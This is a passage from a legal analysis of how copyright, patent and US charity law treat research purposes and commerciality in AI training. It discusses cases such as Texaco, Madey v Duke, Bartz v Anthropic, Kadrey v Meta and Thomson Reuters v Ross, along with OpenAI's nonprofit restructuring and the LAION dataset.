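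An American appeals court considered whose purpose counts under such a licence in *Great Minds v FedEx Office* (2018). Great Minds, an education non-profit, had released maths materials for non-commercial use, and school districts paid FedEx to copy them. The court ruled for FedEx because it was copying on behalf of schools whose use was non-commercial. A university that rents a cloud company's computers to train a model on data licensed for non-commercial use could make a similar argument. The cloud company could not rely on that argument if it kept the model for its own services.

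Companies' research divisions use these licences too. The chip company NVIDIA released NV-Embed-v2, a model that represents texts as numbers so that search software can compare them, under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. *The Commercial Tax* (2026) traces the restriction to the training data, which included a Microsoft dataset intended only for non-commercial research. An NVIDIA representative said publicly that the company could not declare the model commercial because it had used such data. NVIDIA directs commercial users to a paid service with a separate licence, so a free research model can help advertise a paid product. This indirect benefit might be enough to make the training commercial under Rosati's standard, but under a test of primary purpose it would matter only if it were the main aim.

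Restrictions like Microsoft's are common. Mahari and Longpre report that 23% of supervised training datasets have research or non-commercial licences, based on an audit of 1,800 datasets that was launched in 2023. Academic institutions had created 69% of the audited datasets. The 23% is a share of datasets regardless of their size, and it combines two different conditions. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), which reports the original audit, groups non-commercial and academic-only licences together because the distinction rarely matters to developers, but it can matter to a hybrid lab. A company scientist might be able to use a non-commercial dataset for a side study, but an academic-only licence would exclude the same study because the scientist works for a company.

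The audit found that the restricted datasets covered a wider variety of tasks, topics and sources than those available for commercial use. Even a permissive licence may not be enough to allow commercial use, because the websites or AI models that supplied the material can have their own terms. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) checked both the licences and the source terms, and found that less than 0.1% of the text content was clearly usable for commercial purposes.

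Developers may also not know that a restriction exists. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, into software applications. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, a permissive licence had replaced the restrictive terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found the same pattern between models and their adapted versions, some of which had licences that allow sale even though the original model's licence was non-commercial. Only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face list their training datasets in the site's metadata, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), so a company that checks only a model's label may not discover that the model was trained on research-only data.

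## Research by companies and universities in American copyright and patent law

American copyright law has no statutory exception for text and data mining, so researchers who copy works without a licence usually rely on fair use. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists research among the purposes for which copying can be fair, but judges still weigh four factors to decide whether it is: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market.

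Under the first factor of fair use, American courts consider whether the use is commercial or for "nonprofit educational purposes". A commercial aim can rule out the British exception for text and data mining altogether, but American courts can find that other considerations outweigh it. A lab that does research and sells products can therefore rely on fair use, and a university can lose a fair use case.

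### Commercial use as a matter of degree

In a 1984 case about video recorders, the Supreme Court said that commercial copying was presumptively unfair. It abandoned that presumption ten years later in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*, a case about rap group 2 Live Crew's commercial parody of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman". The justices pointed out that Americans generally do research, teaching and news reporting for profit, so the presumption would have excluded most of the examples in section 107.

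*Campbell* gave more weight to whether a use is transformative, meaning that it adds something new, with a further purpose or a different character. The more transformative a use is, the less its commercial nature counts against it.

The Court limited this idea in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Andy Warhol had based a series of portraits of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. In 2016, the foundation that owns Warhol's copyrights licensed one of the portraits to a magazine publisher for $10,000. Goldsmith also licensed photographs of Prince to magazines, so the two uses had much the same purpose. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer’s Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI*, the first factor often weighs against a commercial use that shares the original's purpose, unless the user has another strong justification for copying.

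The Warhol Foundation is a nonprofit, but the Court treated its licence as commercial. The majority ruled only on that licence and expressed no view on whether Warhol had been free to make the portraits. In a concurring opinion, Justice Gorsuch suggested that showing the same portrait in a nonprofit museum might well be fair use. By the same reasoning, a lab could be allowed to copy books for an experiment but need a different justification for copying them to build a product.

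### The scientist's photocopies at Texaco

The leading case on research inside a company is the Second Circuit's *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc* (1994). The American Geophysical Union and 82 other publishers of scientific journals sued the oil company Texaco because its researchers photocopied articles without permission. Texaco employed 400 to 500 research scientists. Casebriefs' *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc* recounts that one of them, Donald Chickering, was chosen at random to represent the group.

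Chickering studied catalysts at Texaco, which subscribed to the *Journal of Catalysis* and circulated the issues among its staff. When he saw an article that might be useful, he got a photocopy for his files. The trial concerned eight of these articles. Texaco argued that the copying was fair because it served research. The trial judge ruled for the publishers in 1992, and the appeal court upheld the ruling two to one.

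The majority thought the trial judge had relied too heavily on the fact that Texaco was a profit-making company and had not distinguished direct from indirect commercial gain. Some users make money directly from the copies, for example by selling them, while other uses mainly benefit the public. The majority placed Chickering's copying between these extremes and called it an "intermediate use". It earned Texaco nothing directly, but it made his research easier, and that research might have led to new products.

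Texaco argued that the judges should consider the use and not the user. The majority found this too simple, since an organisation's aims help to explain a use's purpose. Texaco gained at least indirectly from the copying, which counted somewhat against it. The majority gave more weight to the fact that the photocopies were not transformative. They gave Chickering his own set of articles to keep near his laboratory, and they let Texaco supply many scientists from a few subscriptions.

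The articles were mostly factual, which favoured Texaco, but Chickering had copied them in full. On the fourth factor, the majority counted the licence fees the publishers had lost. Companies could already buy licences to photocopy articles from the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells them for publishers. The majority thought copying without payment was less fair when there was a workable way to pay.

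Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that copying articles for reference was an ordinary part of research. He also thought the reasoning about lost fees was circular, because publishers are entitled to a fee only if the copying is not fair use. The majority partly answered this by counting only markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. But publishers can still strengthen their case by setting up a licensing scheme, and many now sell licences for AI training.

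Texaco settled in 1995 for a seven-figure sum, but the decision still binds the federal trial courts in New York. It helps a company's research division somewhat, because judges there have to distinguish a scientist's experiment from the sale of a product. It helps little if the division copies works for the same purpose that people usually buy them for, particularly if the division could have bought a licence.

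The majority did not decide the case of a professor or an independent scientist who copied articles for independent research, so *Texaco* does not settle whether a university lab would win.

### Madey v Duke and the business of a university

A university did lose such a dispute in patent law. John Madey, a physicist, moved his laser laboratory from Stanford to Duke University in 1989. He personally owned two patents covering some of the equipment, as Casebriefs' *Madey v. Duke University* explains. He directed the laboratory for almost a decade but fell out with Duke and left. Duke kept using the equipment, and Madey sued.

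In *Madey v. Duke*, Duke relied on the experimental use defence, which judges created in the nineteenth century for people who built patented machines merely to satisfy their curiosity or to see whether they worked. The trial judge accepted the defence for some of Duke's use, on the basis that the university's work was academic and non-commercial. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, disagreed in a 2002 opinion by Judge Gajarsa.

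Under the appeal court's rule, the defence covers only use for amusement, idle curiosity or strictly philosophical inquiry. According to UNCTAD's *Madey v. Duke University*, it does not cover anything that furthers the user's "legitimate business", even if the user has no commercial aim. Duke's business was research and education, and even a project with no possible commercial application furthered that business by helping the university teach students, gain prestige and attract grants.

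The court sent the case back for the trial judge to apply the narrower defence, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Cai, in *Madey v. Duke University*, concluded that the ruling had practically eliminated the defence for academic research. The court said that non-profit status was not decisive, but Saunders (2003) objected that its approach still made the defence depend on the status of the user. A university might infringe a patent by doing an experiment that would be exempt if a hobbyist did it, because only the university is in the business of doing experiments.

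American patent law has a broader exemption for some medical research. Since 1984, a statute has allowed the use of patented inventions to develop information for submission to regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration, and the Supreme Court has extended this to some early laboratory work. Drug companies can use the exemption as freely as universities. It depends on the activity, so nobody needs to decide whether research is the organization's business.

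States are generally immune from damages claims in federal court for patent and copyright infringement, and state universities usually share that immunity. Duke, a private university, did not have it. The immunity does not depend on whether the university was doing research.

### Applying Madey's reasoning to AI

If judges applied the "legitimate business" rule to copyright, hardly any institution doing AI research could rely on a research purpose. A company's research division helps it develop products and recruit staff, a university lab attracts students and grants, and a charity that builds datasets advances its own mission. All three would be copying in the course of their legitimate business. The rule might still protect someone who trained a small model at home out of curiosity, but such people produce very little of the research the law is supposed to encourage.

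This is a good argument against using *Madey* as a general definition of research. It is weaker as a prediction about copyright cases, because the experimental use defence and fair use have different roles. A patent gives its owner control over making and using an invention, even privately and without reducing the owner's sales. In return, the owner must publish how the invention works, so other scientists can learn from the patent without using the invention. Copyright leaves facts, ideas and methods free for everyone, and fair use helps people reach and reuse them. Congress also named research in section 107, whereas judges created the experimental use defence and have kept it narrow.

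Even so, a similar concern arises in both copyright and patent law when a work or invention is made for researchers. Laboratories are the main customers for a specialised laser, so a broad research defence could leave its inventor with few paying customers. Scientists are the main readers of the *Journal of Catalysis*, and the *Texaco* majority was unwilling to let a large research organisation stop paying for extra copies. By this reasoning, a university that copied a commercial collection of training data, sold mainly to AI researchers, would have a weaker fair use argument than one that copied novels to study how language changes.

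*Madey* applies to patents on AI itself. A university lab that uses a patented training method without permission cannot defend itself by saying that it only publishes papers. The patent owner could sue, but owners have little reason to do so over most academic experiments, since they could recover little money and might antagonise future employees and partners.

### What the AI training rulings did with commerciality

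In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled in cases about companies' commercial language models, and neither treated the profit motive as decisive. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had copied to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, and so was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. He found the training highly transformative, and the company's commercial aims played little part in that finding.

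Alsup ruled, however, that Anthropic's library of more than seven million books downloaded from pirate sites was not fair use. He treated building a permanent, general-purpose library as a separate use from training, because Anthropic kept books even after deciding not to train on them. In his order, he quoted a remark from the hearing that people cannot take any textbook they want just by claiming a research purpose.

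A hybrid lab may therefore need to justify each store of copied works separately. A folder that scientists keep in case it is useful for a future project is more like Anthropic's library than a training run, whatever the lab calls it.

Anthropic settled the authors' claims for $1.5 billion. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review Alsup's ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

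Two days after that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, which thirteen authors had brought over the Llama models. Anyone can download Llama's weights for free, but Chhabria still considered the training commercial because Meta expected generative AI to bring in very large revenues. His reasoning weakens the argument that an open release makes a research division's work non-commercial. Meta nevertheless won the first factor because Chhabria found the training highly transformative. As PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains, he therefore thought the plaintiffs had to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of it.

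Chhabria thought that a better-prepared case would often succeed. He was concerned about market dilution, in which a model trained on books helps people produce so many competing books that the originals sell fewer copies. According to Contreras's (2026) summary of the American rulings, the position after *Kadrey* is that training is usually unfair, and Meta won because of "poor lawyering". Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* points out that Alsup had rejected the idea that competition from new, non-infringing text counts as market harm.

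Their disagreement matters to academic researchers too. If dilution counts against fair use, it matters whether a university releases its model. Studying a model privately causes almost no dilution, but releasing a capable writing model may cause as much as a company's release does. Chhabria suggested that training for a nonprofit purpose such as medical research might be fair despite some dilution, so purpose could still matter in a close case.

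The ruling did not cover the authors' claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them. Contreras reported in July 2026 that a trial on the remaining issues was scheduled and that nobody had brought an early appeal against the fair use ruling.

### Thomson Reuters v Ross

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer, ROSS Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Three computer science students at the University of Toronto had entered an IBM competition with an idea for answering legal questions by computer, then founded ROSS to build an AI search engine for lawyers. Users could type a question in ordinary language and get relevant passages from judges' opinions, which are free of copyright.

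To train its legal search tool, ROSS hired a firm called LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and several passages from court opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to opinions on its research service, Westlaw. In 2025, the district court ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 of the headnotes without holding a trial.

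Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) upheld that result for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, calling the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS ran a for-profit service and compared it directly with Westlaw in its advertising. It hoped lawyers would use the service as a substitute, and some firms had already switched.

ROSS argued that training gave the headnotes a new purpose because ROSS's users never saw them. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, quotes the court as calling the use "minimally transformative, at best". Westlaw used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a tool that did the same. ROSS could have written its questions from about ten million free opinions. The headnotes were quicker to use, but the judges did not accept convenience as a justification.

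The students' competition entry did not help ROSS, and there is little reason it should have, since the copying at issue was for the company's product. The case therefore does not show how the court would treat a student who copied headnotes for a thesis. A student writing about methods of legal search would have a stronger argument, because a thesis is not a rival service. But if the student put a working search engine online for free, it might draw users away from Westlaw even if nobody made any money.

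Non-commercial copying can still infringe copyright when the copies compete with the original. In 2024, the Second Circuit ruled against the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that had scanned printed books and lent out the digital copies. The judges accepted that the lending was non-commercial, but found that it served the same purpose as the publishers' own e-books and threatened the market for them.

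The reverse can also happen. Earlier in 2026, the Third Circuit considered a case in which a nonprofit that writes technical standards sued UpCodes, a company that puts building codes online, some of which are part of the law. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc* reports that the trial judge found public access to the law to be a transformative purpose, even though the use was partly commercial. The Third Circuit agreed that UpCodes should not have to take the standards down while the case continued. The decision was preliminary, but together with *Ross* it suggests that the judges cared more about what each company offered the public than about its profit motive.

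The reach of *Ross* is unclear. A chatbot developer can distinguish the case both because ROSS's system did not generate text and because it competed directly with the works used to train it. Rightholders see the case as more significant. Madigan (2026) argues this for the Copyright Alliance, which represents them, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. ROSS has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

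The next major ruling may come from New York, where newspapers and authors are suing OpenAI. In early November, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that publishers claiming rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a fair use decision. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) argues that the commercial nature of the use is "essentially irrelevant" in this case because the training was so transformative. The Copyright Alliance (2026) replies that the training was not transformative, and that even if it were, that would not decide the case.

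Both briefs cite *Texaco*, which binds the trial judge. OpenAI sells its models, so its gain is much more direct than Texaco's was. But Chickering's photocopies served the same purpose as the journal, whereas a language model does many things that a newspaper does not. The judge could therefore find OpenAI's use both more commercial and more transformative than Texaco's. The licensing question from 1994 also arises again, because the Copyright Alliance argues that a robust market for training licences now exists.

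### The Copyright Office's scale

The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, published a report on generative AI training in May 2025, before the *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rulings. The Office described a range of cases instead of proposing a single rule. It considered non-commercial research or analysis likely to be fair use if the model cannot reproduce parts of the works in its output. It thought fair use was unlikely to cover a developer who copies expressive works from pirate sites to generate competing content when licences are reasonably available. It expected many uses to fall between these two cases.

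Besides their commercial character, the two ends differ in where the works came from, what the model can produce, and whether the developer could have bought a licence. A company's scientists might train a small model on lawfully bought novels, measure how it learns grammar and never release it. Their work would be close to the favourable end in most respects, even if their employer hoped to gain from the findings. A university that trained an unrestricted image generator on pirated pictures and released it to the public would be much closer to the unfavourable end.

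The Copyright Office also considered the complaint that companies obtain training data through nonprofits and universities. It looked at whether a use serves commercial purposes and did not treat nonprofit status as decisive. Under this approach, a charity may have a good fair use defence for compiling a dataset, but a company that downloads the works to train a product has to justify its own copies. The answer is less clear when the company paid for the dataset and planned to use it from the start, because a judge could reasonably treat the charity's copying as part of the company's project. The same issue arises in lawsuits over datasets built by universities.

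The report does not bind judges, and the Office released it as a pre-publication version. The US government has since filed a brief in the New York litigation, and OpenAI quotes that brief in support of its case, so the Office's scale may not reflect the government's current position.

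## Nonprofits with commercial arms and whose purpose the law counts

When a nonprofit and a company work together, a court applying a research exemption has to decide whose purpose counts. It can look at the entity that did the copying, the whole group that entity belongs to, or the particular act. These approaches may lead to different answers about the same model.

The royalty society GEMA sued two OpenAI companies, the current and former providers of ChatGPT in Europe, because the chatbot could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs. According to the Munich Regional Court's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), the companies argued that the group's parent was founded as a nonprofit, has remained one and does scientific research. GEMA replied that neither defendant was a research organisation, and that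 even the parent would have a commercial purpose if it did research to develop and sell products.

If only the entity matters, GEMA is clearly right, since both defendants were in the business of offering a chatbot. A judge who looked at the whole group would have to weigh a charity's mission against a company's revenue, while one who looked at the act would consider the purpose of the copying. On that test, training a model for ChatGPT is commercial whoever owns the company, but the same company's published study of how models memorise songs might not be.

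GEMA won most of its case against OpenAI in November 2025, but summaries differ on why the research exception did not help OpenAI. Hogan Lovells reports that the judges thought the text and data mining exceptions covered only copies made for analysis, and that the copies inside the model did not serve that purpose. On that reasoning, a university would have lost too, and the parent's nonprofit status made no difference. Digital Watch's *OpenAI loses German copyright lawsuit over song lyrics reproduction* reports instead that the court rejected OpenAI's claim to be a nonprofit research institute. The case has gone to the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

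American charity law offers more guidance because tax officials have long had to decide whether a nonprofit's research serves the public or a company.

### Research under American charity law

Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code exempts organisations from federal income tax if they operate exclusively for purposes such as charity, education or science. The regulation that implements the section, the IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), still allows an insubstantial part of an organisation's activities to serve other purposes. But the organisation must serve a public rather than a private interest, and its earnings must not benefit private shareholders or individuals.

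Both basic and applied research can qualify as scientific research, but work that is an ordinary part of running a business, such as routine product testing, does not. A nonprofit that tests AI models for the labs might still qualify under a separate heading, "testing for public safety", which includes checking whether electrical products are safe for the public.

The research must also be in the public interest. It meets this condition if the organisation makes the results available to everyone on equal terms, works for a government body, or aims to benefit the public, for example by looking for a cure or publishing what it learns.

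An organisation does not qualify as scientific if it does research only for its creators, unless they are charities themselves. An AI company therefore cannot set up a tax-exempt institute to do research only for the company. An organisation also does not qualify if it keeps control of a substantial share of the patents, copyrights, processes or formulae that result from its research without making them available to the public.

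A nonprofit that kept its model weights and training methods secret could have trouble meeting the rule on processes and formulae. It might reply that anyone can buy access to the model on the same terms. The regulation's research rules date from the early 1960s, and their wording does not settle whether access to a model is enough.

The IRS, the American tax authority, applied these rules to company-sponsored research in *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976). A scientific charity did research under contracts with companies and published most of the results soon after each project ended, waiting only long enough for the sponsor to apply for patents. The IRS considered this research in the public interest, even though the companies paid for it and owned any resulting patents.

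The IRS treated projects as an unrelated business when the charity agreed to keep the results secret or delay publication because the sponsor wanted to control when competitors learned of them. The charity had to promptly publish substantially everything useful to the public, and a patent's own disclosure was not enough.

Under this ruling, two projects in the same laboratory for the same sponsor can be taxed differently. Many AI companies protect their methods through secrecy rather than patents, so a nonprofit that works for them may struggle to meet the publication condition.

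### When a charity does business

A charity can run a business, even a substantial one, if the business furthers its charitable purpose, but the charity's primary purpose cannot be to run an unrelated business. A museum can charge for entry and remain a charity, and a research institute could charge for a model if distributing it advanced the institute's scientific mission.

Courts have made tax exemption less predictable through the commerciality doctrine, under which a charity can lose its exemption if it operates too much like a company. In *Living Faith v. Commissioner* (1991), a federal appeals court denied an exemption to a religious nonprofit that ran vegetarian restaurants and health food shops. The nonprofit considered healthy eating part of its religious mission, but it competed with ordinary restaurants, charged similar prices and advertised. A nonprofit that sold chatbot subscriptions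 at market prices would face the same objection, even if it believed its chatbot benefited humanity.

A charity that keeps its tax exemption may still owe tax on profits from an unrelated business that it carries on regularly. This tax on unrelated business income is meant to stop charities from undercutting companies that pay tax. A business counts as unrelated if it does not contribute importantly to the charity's purpose other than by raising money, even if the charity spends that money on research.

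Congress exempted much research income from this tax, based on both the type of organization and the work it does. Universities and hospitals owe no tax on research fees, whoever the customer is. Other charities owe no tax on research fees from private customers only if they mainly do fundamental research and make the results freely available. A university could therefore do a secret project for an AI company without paying tax on the fee, while an independent institute might have to pay.

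### Why a charity may own a company

A charity can avoid some of these problems by putting its business in a subsidiary. Tax law generally treats a corporation as separate from its owner, so the subsidiary's sales do not count as the charity's own activities. The subsidiary pays ordinary corporate tax, and the charity can usually receive its dividends tax-free.

A nonprofit and its commercial subsidiary need separate accounts, the subsidiary has to make its own everyday business decisions, and dealings between them must not divert charitable assets to private owners. A charity can be denied tax exemption even if it pays a fair price. In one example in the IRS regulation, a charity's only activity is teaching a programme that belongs to its president's company. The company sets the tuition fees, supplies the trainers and gets back any new course materials if the licence ends. The charity does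 not qualify, even if the royalties it pays are reasonable, because it operates for the company's benefit.

Tax law generally attributes a partnership's activities to its partners. In a 1998 ruling on hospitals run jointly by charities and companies, the IRS let a charity keep its tax exemption where the charity controlled the venture and the venture's founding documents put charitable purposes ahead of profit, but not where the charity and the company shared control equally.

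Private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, can usually hold only a limited share of a business. Public charities have more freedom, and Eldar and Orberg (2026) list this among the reasons nonprofit control of companies has become more common in the United States. *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* (Aprill) explains that the OpenAI Foundation is still a public charity despite its name. The Chronicle of Philanthropy adds that, unlike private foundations, it therefore does not have to pay out 5% of its assets each year.

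### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said its founders had thought a public charity was the best way to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The charity's founding certificate gave it the purpose of researching, developing and distributing AI technology, which it would seek to make open source "when applicable".

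OpenAI's nonprofit board later decided that donations would not be enough, and in 2019 it created a for-profit arm whose investors accepted a cap on their returns. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes how the board controlled this arm, a limited partnership, through another company that acted as its general partner. The investors also agreed that the partnership would follow the nonprofit's charitable purposes. A further company, in which Microsoft held a minority stake, warned investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

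OpenAI's partnership was similar to the hospital venture that the IRS had approved in 1998. In both, a charity had control and written terms put its mission first. OpenAI could also reasonably argue that the partnership's research was the charity's own.

In November 2023, the board used its control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Aprill and colleagues point out that many of those employees had a financial interest in a company worth $80 billion to $90 billion. The board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not make the decision last.

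OpenAI then proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, objected to ending the nonprofit's oversight, and OpenAI changed the plan. On 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation initially held 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026, so these stakes may have changed.

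Returns are no longer capped. All shareholders now benefit in proportion to their holdings if the company grows, and the Foundation can receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

### The attorneys general's conditions

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the commitments that she required before agreeing not to object. California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains a longer list, with these main terms:

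- **Control.** A special class of shares lets the Foundation appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation can give up these shares, but it must notify California 21 days before consenting to a change of control.
- **Safety.** On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. A Foundation committee can stop the release of a model.
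- **Separate directors.** The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. A second Foundation director had to become independent of that board within a year.
- **Resources.** The company must give the Foundation the research, technology and staff time that it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides.

The mission-only duty addresses part of an objection by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring. The coalition had warned that directors of a public benefit corporation would not have to put the mission first unless the company's charter required it. The charter now requires this for safety and security, but not for most other decisions, such as whether to publish a method or which products to build, and these matter most for a research exemption.

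Critics also doubt that the Foundation will use its powers. When the new structure took effect, seven of its eight directors also sat on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The 2023 dismissal is a counterexample, though its quick reversal supports his claim that the nonprofit lacks real control.

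### Musk v OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued over its move towards profit. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the charity's purpose. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* lists the Foundation and Microsoft among the other defendants. Musk asked the court to remove both executives and dismantle the for-profit company. Ruwitch (2026) reported that he also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the Foundation as much as $150 billion, which means the Foundation could have gained a large sum from a case in which it was a defendant.

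On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge thought an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had missed the deadline was a question of fact.

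Neither OpenAI nor Musk can therefore cite the case as settling whether OpenAI's business is charitable. Even a ruling on the merits might have had little bearing on research exemptions, because a company can be faithful to its charitable parent's mission and still do commercial work.

### Public benefit corporations and nonprofit institutes

A public benefit corporation can distribute its profits to shareholders. Delaware law requires the company's directors to weigh shareholders' returns, the stated public benefit, and the interests of people the company materially affects. Only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue to enforce this duty. The company pays ordinary corporate tax, and its legal form doesn't give it research status.

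Anthropic has this form. It publishes research, and its stated purpose is to develop AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But it would be hard to call it a non-profit or say that it reinvests all its profits, since its shareholders are entitled to hope for a return. A state does not recognise a company's public-interest mission merely by registering its charter. Anthropic would do better to rely on exemptions that depend on a particular act.

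The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, has a much stronger claim to research status. It has released language models with their weights, training data and code, so outsiders can check and repeat the work. This goes well beyond the publication the IRS required of sponsored research in 1976. Companies can use Ai2's results too, but they get them at the same time as everyone else.

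The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's commercial company. This gives the public more protection than Anthropic's legal form does, because attorneys general can supervise the Foundation, but it does not change what the company sells.

### Does nonprofit control make the work non-commercial?

The argument that OpenAI's work is non-commercial because a nonprofit controls it depends partly on whether the nonprofit really is in control. Legally, it is, since the Foundation can replace every director of the company. In practice, the events of 2023 and the overlap between the two boards leave room for doubt. A court could still accept that the nonprofit is in control, because judges usually give weight to legal powers.

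The argument also assumes that the controlling nonprofit's purpose is non-commercial. The Foundation's mission is charitable, but a charitable purpose can be pursued commercially, as when a charity hospital charges patients for treatment. Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that both the business and the Foundation would advance the mission, and that the company's success would increase the value of the Foundation's shares. If OpenAI pursues its mission partly by selling ChatGPT, the mission does not show that those sales are non-commercial.

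The weakest premise is that a parent's purpose extends to everything its subsidiary does. Even charity law, which exists to favour nonprofits, does not work this way. A subsidiary corporation pays tax on its profits even if a charity owns it, and a charity's own business can count as unrelated to its charitable purpose even if all the proceeds fund research. It would be odd for copyright judges to credit a charity's subsidiary with a research purpose when tax officials would not.

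Taylor also wrote that OpenAI "remains a nonprofit". This is correct if "OpenAI" means the Foundation, but in most disputes over training data, a company did the copying. OpenAI's argument may have been stronger before October 2025, because a partnership controlled by the charity did much of the work until then. Even so, a judge applying a purpose test would have had to ask whether the partnership was copying for a study or for a product.

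The parent's purpose matters more when the subsidiary acts for the parent. Suppose the Foundation asked the company's scientists to analyse medical papers and publish the results, using the free services the company must provide. The company would do the copying, but for the charity's project. A judge could reasonably treat that work as non-commercial, just as an American court looked to the schools' purpose when FedEx made their copies.

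### Does company money make a nonprofit commercial?

Taking a company's money does not necessarily make a nonprofit commercial, because the funder does not always determine the purpose of the research. Under some contracts it does, but a donor may have no say in the work, and a sponsor may want an answer that is useful to everyone. The Hamburg appeal court did not treat LAION's outside funding as decisive, and the IRS accepted in 1976 that a sponsor could even own the patents.

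Taken literally, the argument would also disqualify most universities and any institute whose endowment is company shares. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes almost entirely from its stake in a business. It has promised $25 billion, initially for health research and for making society more resilient to AI's risks, and its plans include open health datasets. Building such a dataset would not be commercial just because ChatGPT's success paid for it.

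Money is better evidence of a commercial purpose when the payer gets something the public does not, such as the right to choose the research question, see the results early or stop their publication. Such rights can be valuable. Fortune (2025) reported that under its 2025 deal with OpenAI, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. If a university lab gave a sponsor similar rights and published little, its nonprofit status would be poor evidence that the research was for the public.

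## When research data and models end up in commercial products

A company that neither controls nor funds a research body can still benefit from its work by downloading what it publishes. One well-documented example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION's public dataset and released by Stability AI in August 2022.

### From web page to image generator

EVOX Productions' *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) describes how data gets from web pages into products. EVOX licenses photographs of cars to dealers and car websites. In July 2026 it sued Stability AI; Runway and DeviantArt, which offer related image generators; and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. No court has ruled on the complaint's allegations, but its account of how LAION worked is consistent with the Hamburg courts' findings.

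| Step | Who acts | Copies of the pictures | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pictures with captions | LAION | One download of each picture | German mining exceptions |
| Publishing the dataset | LAION | None, only links | None needed for the pictures |
| Training | Stability AI, Runway and university researchers | New downloads | Each needs its own |
| Releasing the model | Stability AI and Runway, through Hugging Face | Disputed | Depends on whether the model contains copies |
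| Selling a service | DeviantArt and others | Possibly none, unless the output copies a picture | Depends on the model and its output |

LAION found the image links in the web archive Common Crawl. LAION's dataset contains only links, so anyone who wants to train on it must download the pictures again. The exceptions that covered LAION's copies do not automatically cover these new ones.

In its paper on the dataset, LAION wrote that people should use it only for "academic research purposes". EVOX cites this statement to argue that the companies misused the dataset. But LAION also wrote that it did not own the copyright in the pictures, so it could not have licensed them for any purpose.

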